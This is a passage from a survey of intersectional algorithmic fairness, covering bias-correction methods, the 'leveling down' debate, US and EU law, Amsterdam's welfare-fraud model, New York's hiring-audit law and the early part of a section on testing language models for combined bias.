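In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that many comparisons had been unfair to group-specific cutoffs, which researchers tended to treat as a crude baseline. Researchers usually required the cutoffs to produce exact equality between groups but allowed newer methods a small gap, which made it easier for those methods to reach high accuracy. The newer methods also often started from a better model. To remove this second advantage, Cruz and Hardt took each corrected model and chose new cutoffs for accuracy alone. This "unprocessing" shows how good the model's underlying scores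 are.

The researchers trained over 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, with either two or four racial groups. The corrections they tested included exponentiated gradient, which took about ten times as long to train as the model it was correcting. In every data set, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and then set group cutoffs for each size of gap. The result matched or beat every other model with the same gap, within the margin of error. On three of the five census data sets, the winning scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods can be worth trying, if only because they sometimes produce better predictions.

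This is the strongest evidence for a simple correction, but it covers only data in tables, equalized odds and groups defined by race. Theory gives some reason to expect the result when the scores are close to the best possible, which may not be true for photographs or text. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested image models and models that combine images with language, and found no method that was best everywhere. Well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat the specialized corrections, although the study used different criteria to pick the best ordinary and corrected models. Adding randomly altered copies of the training images improved both accuracy and fairness on several data sets.

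Older correction methods still work well on tabular data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that they consistently outperformed corrections that rely on prompting a language model. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which used synthetic records designed to protect privacy, reweighing narrowed the gap in selection rates and barely changed accuracy.

The meaning of an accuracy loss depends on the labels. If a bank measures accuracy against actual repayments, a less accurate model makes more bad loans or refuses more good customers. If the labels are the bank's own past decisions, as in the reweighing example, a model that stops copying the bank's treatment of Black women will lose accuracy by definition.

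### Side effects on the other attribute

Correcting a model's bias on one attribute can worsen its bias on another. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods on five data sets with two protected attributes each. They corrected each model for one attribute and then measured fairness for the other. Fairness for the other attribute fell in 57.5% of cases on average, and the drop was large in 29.1%.

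The averages combine methods with very different results. With reject option classification, fairness for the other attribute fell in 85% of cases, usually by a lot. Many of the people near the cutoff are white women and Black men, who each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. Correcting for sex then means approving more of the white women and refusing more of the Black men, which widens the racial gap. Reweighing reduced fairness for the other attribute about half the time, but the drop was large in only 2.5% of cases.

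When Chen and colleagues applied the methods to both attributes at once, reweighing narrowed the largest gap between combined groups in 90% of cases, while reject option classification did so in under 7%. Even the better methods left most of the gap. Reweighing reduced the largest difference in selection rates by 20% on average. The prejudice remover, which penalizes a model during training if its predictions depend on the protected attributes, achieved the biggest reduction, 42%.

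Correcting for two attributes lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4%, only slightly more than the 2.1% for one attribute. The loss in F1, a score that falls more than accuracy when a model predicts the rarer outcome badly, doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%. For the prejudice remover, the F1 loss was 10.4%. Most fairness studies measure only accuracy, which would not have shown these losses in F1.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a deliberately poor alternative, in which they replaced more and more of a model's predictions with the most common outcome. This makes the model fairer only because it becomes equally useless for everybody. The methods offered a better trade-off than this alternative in only 52% of cases on average.

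### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues designed a training method for the case where there are too many combined groups to list in advance. It is a game between two algorithms. The learner looks for an accurate model, and the auditor looks for the group with the highest γ score (its share of the population times its gap from the overall rate). Each round has two steps:

- The learner trains a model that keeps down both its errors and the unfairness to all the groups the auditor has named so far.
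- The auditor takes the average of all the models so far and names the group that this average treats worst.

Both steps are the same kind of weighted prediction task that exponentiated gradient uses. The game should settle when the auditor can't find a group above the limit on γ. If the learner could help one group only by hurting another, the auditor would find the second group in a later round, and the learner would have to account for both.

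In their 2018 study on four data sets, Kearns and colleagues used the game to even out false positive rates. They compared it with a version of Agarwal's method that constrained each attribute separately.

| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Single-attribute training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Much worse for combined groups |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Nearly as good |
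| Adult (sample) | 2,021 | 3 | Much worse |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Much worse |

On Communities and Crime, where the model predicts which American communities have high rates of violent crime, the worst γ score fell from 0.026 to under 0.005. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 26 points to less than 5. The error rate rose by a third, from 12% to 16%. On the Student data, the game removed all the measured unfairness and added about two percentage points of error. Single-attribute training got γ no lower than 0.002 and added more than three points of error.

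A developer can't tell from the number of protected attributes whether the simpler correction, single-attribute training, will be enough. It was enough on Law School, which has few protected attributes, but the difference between the two methods was large on Adult, which has even fewer.

On Communities and Crime, the first model wrongly labeled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. This had reversed by the seventh round and reversed again by the thirteenth, before the swings died down. On Adult, the game hadn't settled after about 180,000 rounds. A developer can still pick a good model from those the game produces along the way.

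For all of these results, the researchers measured fairness and error on the records they had used for training. They did this to study the algorithm itself, but a model can fit accidental features of a few hundred students and do worse on new ones. What the game corrects also depends on its auditor. The regression they used can't detect the bias in the cancellation table, so the learner would never have to correct it.

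### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed a different goal in 2018, which is to make scores accurate for every group in a large collection. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the condition for multicalibration. For each group c and each score v,

|E[c(x) × (y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α

Here f(x) is a person's score, y is 1 for a positive outcome and 0 otherwise, c(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and α is the permitted error.

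An example with 200 loan applicants, all with a repayment score of 0.7, shows what this adds to ordinary calibration:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 50 repay | 30 of 50 repay | 70 of 100 |
| White | 30 of 50 repay | 40 of 50 repay | 70 of 100 |
| All | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

The score is right for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but it is ten points too high for Black women. The correction looks for a group and a score with an error like this and moves the group's score to its actual rate:

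new score = old score + average of (y − old score) in the group

For Black women, the corrected score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The search then starts again. Of the Black applicants, only the men still have a score of 0.7, and 80% of them repay, so their score goes up to 0.8. Two more steps correct the scores of white women and white men.

Every step makes the predictions more accurate. Among the 50 Black women, the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24, a reduction equal to the square of the ten-point correction. Since squared error can't go below zero and each step removes at least a minimum amount, the process has to stop. Finding the next group is the hard part, and it is the same search problem an auditor faces. A less demanding version, multiaccuracy, checks only each group's average error, not its error at every score.

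Multicalibration therefore avoids the usual loss of accuracy, but it guarantees less. In the example, Black women end up with a lower score and may get fewer loans. Error rates can still differ between groups, as the impossibility results imply. Small groups also get less protection, because the condition averages over everyone with the same score. Black women are a quarter of the 200 applicants, so their ten-point error counts as 0.025 and would be allowed if α were 0.03.

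### Penalizing only well-supported gaps

A correction that acts on every measured gap will also act on gaps due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a training method called SAFER to limit this. In each round, SAFER mainly penalizes an estimate of each group's significant excess, the part of its gap that chance can't explain. It also applies a weak penalty to all gaps, because training otherwise tends to stall when a gap approaches the level that chance could explain.

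The paper compares methods by their prediction loss after each has removed at least half of the statistically supported unfairness. SAFER had the lowest average loss on all five data sets, though on German Credit its lead over a plain penalty was within the margin of error. Exponentiated gradient removed half the unfairness on only two data sets, and with a much higher loss. These results are less impressive than they sound because the measure of unfairness is the one SAFER was designed to reduce, and some of the other methods, including exponentiated gradient, did not use the same underlying neural network.

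An experiment on German Credit provides better evidence for the allowance for chance. Almost none of the gaps there were statistically significant. A strong penalty without the allowance raised the prediction loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving everyone a 50% probability. With the allowance, the loss stayed at about 0.53.

The paper acknowledges that the method will also leave real bias uncorrected in groups too small for a significant result.

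### Leveling down

In the equalized-odds example, the bank matched men's and women's error rates by deciding some women's applications at random. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to corrections like this, which close a gap by making some people worse off, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They call this "leveling down", a term from a philosophical objection to treating equality as a goal in itself. If equality is such a goal, the objection goes, then harming the better-off seems to count as an improvement even when it helps nobody.

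Their main example is a system that screens patients for lung cancer risk and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose it finds 60 of every 100 future cancers in Black patients and 80 of every 100 in white patients. The hospital can flag more of the borderline Black patients, which raises the first figure to 70 but leads to some unnecessary scans. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the hospital can only close the remaining gap by flagging fewer borderline white patients. Both rates are then 70, but the system misses ten more of every 100 future cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

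Developers seldom choose this outcome deliberately. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the same true positive rate in each group but doesn't specify what that rate should be. Software usually picks the most accurate model that satisfies the requirement. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction is least certain, and both groups have some uncertain predictions. Changing a few decisions in each group therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the other's, so the software lowers one rate and raises the other until they match.

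Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from the two toolkits. The disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell, both with Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient on the Adult data and with AI Fairness 360's reweighing on German Credit. The advantaged group's decline would be missing from a report that gave only the gap between the groups. They also cite image recognition research by Dominik Zietlow and co-authors, in which most methods reduced the average true positive rate of every group.

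In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how common this is in tabular data. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks with one protected attribute, for 256 combinations. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 of them and fell in 8, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19. Reweighing, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's average rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. In tasks with groups defined by combinations of attributes, the rate of the least favored group rose in 57 of 84 cases and fell in 4.

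That is a transfer from one group to another, and it answers the most serious version of the objection, at least for tables. Some transfers are unavoidable. A company with ten jobs to fill can hire more women only by hiring fewer men. Losing a favorable decision also isn't always a harm that matters morally. A man who would default has little reason to complain if the bank stops mistakenly approving him. The cancer example is different because the hospital could keep finding the white patients' cancers without taking anything from Black patients.

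For such cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "leveling up", in which the developer sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea by applying the most effective of their eight methods only to the disadvantaged group and leaving the original decisions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group did about as well as before, and overall accuracy was similar. The share of people who got the favorable decision rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the method was applied to everyone. A bank with enough money could probably make the extra loans, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not make extra hires.

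This version scored worse on the usual fairness metrics because the advantaged group kept its higher rate. Its gap in selection rates was significantly worse than the full correction's in 16 of the 32 tasks and better in one. A regulator who judged models only by that gap would prefer the correction that took favorable decisions away from people in the advantaged group, even though the other group gained nothing.

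### Legal doubts about separate cutoffs

Group-specific cutoffs did best in the comparison by Cruz and Hardt, but they are the correction most likely to break American law, because they openly treat two people with the same score differently based on race or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on similar grounds, so a bank that set a lower cutoff for Black women would risk a lawsuit from the men and white women it refused.

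The other corrections are less exposed to legal challenge because the finished model does not need anyone's race or sex as an input, but they are not clearly safe. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and it had none. A company that retrains its hiring model after seeing the results by race could face a similar argument.

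The legal scholar Pauline Kim disputes the assumption that any use of race in building a model discriminates against white people. Developers make many choices, such as which data to collect and which outcome to predict, and she argues that they can lawfully consider race in some of them. On this view, a bank that suspects its records underrate Black women could look for better information about their ability to repay and then apply one cutoff to everyone.

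## How developers and regulators use the tests, 2021 to 2026

The people who run bias tests and the rules they work under both affect whether a bank learns how its model treats Black women. Researchers have interviewed the testers, watched them work and read their code. New York City now requires one kind of audit to cover combined groups, but US federal policy has turned against the legal idea behind such audits.

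### How practitioners use the toolkits

Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits in 2021 and used a focus group, interviews and a survey to find out what practitioners needed from them. Thirunahari's summary of their paper, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, lists the gaps they found. The toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on choosing a metric. Some results overwhelmed users with information, others were oversimplified, and colleagues without technical training needed a "translation" of them. Practitioners also had trouble fitting the toolkits into their existing software and adapting them to their own cases.

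In 2022, Wesley Deng and co-authors watched people from industry think aloud as they used toolkits, then ran an anonymous online survey. Their interviewees recognized the limits of their knowledge and wanted help from experts in the field where the model would operate. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) write in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* that practitioners in this and similar studies often redefined their task inappropriately to suit the tool. For example, a bank that sets the size of each loan might reduce its decisions to "approved" and "refused" because most metrics are designed for two outcomes. It would then fail to notice if its model approved women as often as men but lent them less.

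Balayn and colleagues studied whether toolkits change how people work by giving 30 practitioners a model to develop and interviewing them about it. Eleven already knew Fairlearn and nine knew AIF360. The other ten did one exercise, took a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second exercise, so the researchers could compare their work before and after the tutorial, and with that of the experienced users. The toolkits made people more aware of fairness metrics and corrections, and more likely to use them. They had no effect on how much people thought about harms that the metrics leave out, or about whether anyone should build the system at all. Some practitioners treated the metrics as a box to tick. Training, personal background and especially employers' incentives also shaped what people did, so a better toolkit alone would probably not change much.

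The participants were volunteers, some of whom the researchers recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels, and they probably cared more about fairness than most developers do. The before-and-after comparison also included only ten people.

Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, examined code instead of asking developers about it. They found 1,096 public GitHub projects that seemed to use a fairness toolkit, but only 20 remained after filtering for practical applications. In those 20, developers mostly measured fairness and seldom corrected bias. They usually added the metrics early and rarely changed them afterward. The few corrections came later and didn't last long. Unchanged code may still be running every week, since a metric that works needs little editing. But if a developer chose at the start to compare men with women, and nobody revisited that choice,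 the project could keep missing bias against Black women. Private companies' code, which the researchers could not see, may look different.

Developers were actively maintaining only 20 of the 62 open-source fairness projects that Mim (2025) counted in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, cite evaluations in which tools failed because software they relied on had changed, or in which tools required more expertise than testers had. They built a chatbot that reviews a test plan and points out groups the plan leaves out. They tried it on two systems, a sign-language translator and a "smart lipstick", but did not test whether it helps people find more bias.

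### Old data sets, new doubts

Developers choosing a correction have to rely on published comparisons, most of which use the same few data sets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 data sets to see how much the choice of data sets matters. Combining each with the protected attributes it records gave them 136 test cases. They ran seven corrections and an uncorrected model five times each on every case, for a total of 5,440 models. No correction was consistently the best, and many changed the results by no more than 0.01. How well a correction worked depended strongly on how easily a computer could predict people's protected attributes from the rest of their records.

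This is good evidence against choosing a correction because it did well on Adult or COMPAS. It is less informative about combined groups because Simson and colleagues reduced protected attributes to two values, usually a majority and a minority, to suit all seven methods. A test case that combined race and sex therefore still compared only two groups.

They also point to serious coding mistakes in the standard data sets. The best-documented example is German Credit, which has a single column for sex and marital status. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping checked the original German sources and found that the usual key to this column is wrong. The 310 people whom researchers had been counting as women are a mixture of women who were or had been married and men who were single, a mistake that no fairness metric could have detected. AIF360's documentation breaks down German Credit by sex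 and age, so its figures for younger women don't describe younger women, although the arithmetic is correct.

### What applicants think is fair

Developers usually choose the metric, and the people whose applications the model will assess have no say. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 30 people without AI training examined a credit model and chose the characteristics that mattered, a metric for each one, and the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. The analysis leaves out four of them, who thought fairness meant judging people only on their ability to repay.

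None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics experts use most. Their favorite was counterfactual fairness, which requires the model to give the same answer if only one fact about a person changes. Metrics that participants had designed themselves, often by combining two existing ones, came second. Participants also looked beyond protected attributes. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model treated people differently for having a telephone, which the German Credit dataset records.

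Participants set strict limits, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers. Luo and colleagues contrast these with the 10% or 20% that experts commonly allow. But the participants did not have to weigh strict limits against refused loans or higher interest rates, so they could ask for more fairness without giving anything up. Most were also under 40, and the researchers recruited them partly through a university.

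In a second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wrote 47 criteria of their own. The largest group, with 18 criteria, concerned how the model reaches a decision, and ten of those ruled out using certain information, such as a person's sex or whether they have a telephone.

A model that doesn't use sex as an input can still be biased against women. It automatically passes a simple counterfactual test, because changing an applicant's recorded sex can't affect its output. But if the model relies on occupation, and women work in different occupations from men, it may underrate women.

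### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city left sensitive characteristics out of the model, tested it for bias, corrected it and tested it again in use. By contrast, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

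The model, Smart Check, learned from records of past cases and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* mentions addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims among the records the model drew on. The model calculated a risk score from this information, and officials were to investigate applicants with high scores. The main concern about bias was how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group, picking out applications that turned out to need no investigation.

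In early tests, the model wrongly targeted migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, the same kind of correction as AIF360's reweighing. Before the pilot, it said in the Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. It also said the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation.

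Neither claim held up when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023. The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly targeted Dutch nationals and women. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, from The Digital Speaker, is the short account that traces these changes most fully. An introduction to the press investigation, published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, confirms the bias against women and says that this bias led the city to scrap the system. The investigation, by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, drew on several versions of the model and on pilot data that the city had released. The city had also found the model ineffective, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy of the article.

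A likely reason for the reversal is that the people officials investigated in the past were not a random sample of applicants. If the old records exaggerated the difference between migrants and Dutch nationals, for instance, a correction large enough to remove the difference in those records would be too large for the live applications. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in each group.

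The city and the press described the results one characteristic at a time, for women or for Dutch nationals. That leaves the combined groups open. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 25% of women, 15% of men, 22% of Dutch nationals and 18% of everyone else. If the four combined groups are equally large, both of these invented sets of rates fit:

| Wrongly flagged | Dutch men | Dutch women | Other men | Other women |
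|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 15% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
| Second possibility | 24% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

In the first case, the city has moved the burden from migrants to Dutch women. In the second, the headline would be the same, but the model would treat migrant women worst.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City now requires bias audits of hiring software to compare subgroups such as Black women, which the EEOC told employers in 1979 they did not need to do. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

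The city's rules prescribe the calculation. The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one in the same set. The rules illustrate this with invented figures, including these:

| Combined group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
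| White women | 197 of 385 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 75 of 164 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American men | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 |

For Black men the ratio is 42.0/52.2, or 0.81. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants gives 0.84, so looking at race and sex together reveals only a slightly larger gap here. If an employer had the selection rates in the loan table from earlier sections, the same audit would have to report a ratio of 0.44 for Black women, which separate tests by sex and race miss. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published this figure would have complied with it, although the figure might help someone sue under Title VII.

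Many hiring tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

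An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 24 Native American men in the example are about 1% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. The auditor has to justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

A percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to test. In an audit of 500 applicants, the auditor must calculate a ratio for a group of ten, which is exactly 2%, though two or three decisions could change that ratio completely. In an audit of 100,000, the auditor may omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough to reveal a gap of a few percentage points. Software companies often pool data from many employers, so their audits are most likely to have large groups below the 2% limit.

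Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision. If an employer decides that its recruiters give enough weight to other factors, it can post no audit, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or in breach.

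The New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same 32. When the auditors phoned the city's help line with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Enforcement that relies on complaints was unlikely to work well, because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

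### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

An auditor can't calculate a rate for Black women without knowing who is Black. In the European Union, getting that information is legally as well as practically difficult, because the General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organizations to process data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, with looser rules, so a European bank can test for bias against women much more easily than for bias against Black women.

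Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act of 2024 makes an exception to the usual restrictions on processing sensitive personal data, such as data on race or health. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and welfare, may process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first conclude that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other organizations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't require them to test for bias against groups defined by combinations of attributes.

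The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and extending the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI without having developed it. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also kept the condition that the processing be strictly necessary.

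### Combined discrimination in European and American law

The EU's highest court has reasoned much as the Missouri court did in *DeGraffenreid*. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. His pension scheme paid one only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so no gay man of his age could have qualified. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or age. It added that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination when there was no discrimination on either ground alone.

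EU legislation has since gone further, at least on pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 expressly covers discrimination based on sex in combination with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin. Member states had until June 7, 2026, to put it into national law. But the directive does not require employers to collect data on any ground other than sex, so an employer may not have the figures a Black woman would need to support a combined claim.

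American courts have become more receptive to claims that combine attributes than they were in 1976. After *Jefferies* recognized Black women's claims in 1980, a federal appeals court ruled in *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994) that a judge was wrong to consider an Asian woman's race and sex separately. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), another federal appeals court allowed women over 40 to combine sex with age under Title VII, although that law does not mention age. The Supreme Court has not settled the general question. California settled it for its own civil rights laws in 2024 by stating that they protect against discrimination on any combination of the listed characteristics.

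### Federal policy on disparate impact

These rulings settle who may bring a claim. A person harmed by a neutral-looking model usually also has to rely on disparate-impact law, because there may have been no intent to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and have agencies give such cases low priority. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. The proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, follows the same policy.

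An executive order can't repeal a statute, though, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Workers and many states can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black man over 40 claims that Workday's screening software helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. But private plaintiffs have to pay for their own statisticians, and they see a company's data only if a court orders its release. The loss of federal investigators therefore matters most for small combined groups, where a plaintiff needs the most data to prove a gap.

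### Choosing the metric that passes

A company that chooses its own bias test can pick one that its model passes. The bank in the first section could publish its equal true positive rates and equal predictive values and leave out its impact ratio of 0.67. It could also choose the groups, the cutoff, the period and the size of an acceptable gap. These choices give a company with a bad model many chances to find a good result.

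The impossibility results make this worse. If base rates differ, the company can excuse a failed metric by truthfully saying that some metric had to fail, even if it could have fixed that one. On this view, the 71 metrics in AI Fairness 360 help companies defend themselves more than they protect applicants.

Those who defend letting companies choose the metric argue, correctly, that the right one depends on the harm. A hospital should worry about missing cancers and a court about jailing harmless people, so a law that imposed one metric on both would be wrong about at least one of them. That justifies choosing a metric for each kind of decision, but not letting the company choose after it has seen the results.

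New York's law prescribes the metric, but employers still decide whether the law covers their software, and auditors can use data from other employers in some circumstances. The prescribed metric, the impact ratio, also ignores errors, so a tool could reject the most qualified Black women, accept the least qualified, and still score 1.00.

A better remedy would be to publish the four counts for each group that are used to calculate all the rates in the first section. New York's two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combined groups, so anyone with the 56 counts could calculate whichever rate they thought relevant. Auditors would sometimes have to withhold very small counts to protect privacy, and employers rarely know how rejected candidates would have performed. Even then, publishing the numbers of applicants and selections would prevent a company from using a good average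 to hide a bad ratio.

### Power and the table of groups

Some critics think the whole method misunderstands Crenshaw, and publishing results for more groups would not satisfy them. She used the position of Black women to show how institutions produce disadvantage. A table that crosses race with sex shows who is disadvantaged, but not how that happened or who benefits.

In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong makes two objections to defining fairness across combinations of attributes. The first is that researchers study intersections of attributes when they should study oppression. Race and sex then look like facts about a person no different in kind from height and eye color. The second is that if fairness means equal results for every combined group, there is always a finer group to check, but if researchers stop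 somewhere, the model may be unfair to a group they did not define. The mathematics doesn't determine where to stop. The sensible answer is to look at groups that society oppresses, but that requires the social analysis that the method left out.

Kong's last objection is that the goal of equal rates is only to keep a model from discriminating. Kong calls for a stronger kind of fairness, in which the people who build AI use it to challenge oppression.

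*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), by Anaelia Ovalle and co-authors, reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that most reduced intersectionality to improving a metric across demographic subgroups. The papers seldom discussed the social setting, and those that mentioned power usually considered it only in the building of a model. The title borrows a phrase from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins for the way different systems of power reinforce one another.

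A table of General Motors' 1974 layoffs by race and sex would have shown who lost their jobs, but not that the seniority rule was carrying forward an earlier exclusion in hiring. An engineer who saw only the table might have proposed different seniority cutoffs for different groups and left the hiring practices alone.

The best reply is that the table is evidence and doesn't have to be a theory of oppression. The women who sued General Motors needed a court to look at Black women as a group before anyone would ask why they had lost their jobs. Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates led companies to change their products within months, which a general account of power in the technology industry might not have done. In practice, researchers can also answer Kong's dilemma by testing the groups that history gives them reason to worry about, although this concedes Kong's point that history has to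 come first.

The reply is weaker against objections to the system itself. Even if Amsterdam had succeeded in equalizing Smart Check's rate of wrongful flags across every combination of sex and nationality, the system would still have assigned risk scores to people because they had applied for welfare. In a study described by the Max Planck Society, offering benefit recipients a right of appeal raised their trust in AI for such decisions only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

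## Testing language models for combined bias, 2024 to 2026

The methods in the earlier sections all start from a table that lists each person's group, the model's decision and sometimes the true outcome. Often no such table exists for a language model, which learns from large amounts of text to write replies to requests. For example, a recruiter might paste in a résumé and ask for a summary of the candidate's strengths. The reply is a paragraph with no correct version to compare it with, and the résumé doesn't state the candidate's race.

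Auditors test language models by adapting a method that economists developed to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Similarly, an auditor sends a language model the same request many times, changing only the name or description of the person, and compares the replies. Because the auditor chooses each person's race and sex, the test can include as many members of a combined group, such as Black women, as the budget allows.

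### Which metrics carry over

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python package for testing language models on particular tasks. If an employer limits a model's answers to "interview" or "reject", the older metrics still work, although calculating error rates again requires knowing which candidates would have done the job well. The package can report gaps between groups as differences or ratios, much as AI Fairness 360 does.

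For free text, LangFair has other measures:

- Toxicity: a separate program scores each reply from 0 to 1 for offensive content.
- Stereotypes: LangFair measures how often stereotypical words occur alongside words for a protected group, or uses a program trained to recognize stereotypes.
- Counterfactual fairness: LangFair changes the words for a protected group in a request, then compares the two replies for positive or negative tone and for similarity of wording.

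For models that recommend lists of items, LangFair compares the lists they give in response to paired requests. Users supply their own requests because a model's bias depends on its task. The example code in a companion paper, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), collects 25 replies to each request because a model can answer the same request differently.

LangFair first checks whether the requests mention a protected group. A check for words such as "she" or "Hispanic" would miss a résumé that signals race only through a name such as Latisha. The built-in word swaps cover gender and race or ethnicity, but the paper describes no built-in way to compare combinations of the two.

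A comparison of tone can also miss bias in the content of replies, because résumés can be equally positive in tone but list different jobs and experience. For *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), researchers had OpenAI's GPT write résumés for people with different names. The model gave women less work experience than men, and it gave Black and Hispanic women service jobs and Asian men computing jobs.

### Two résumé studies

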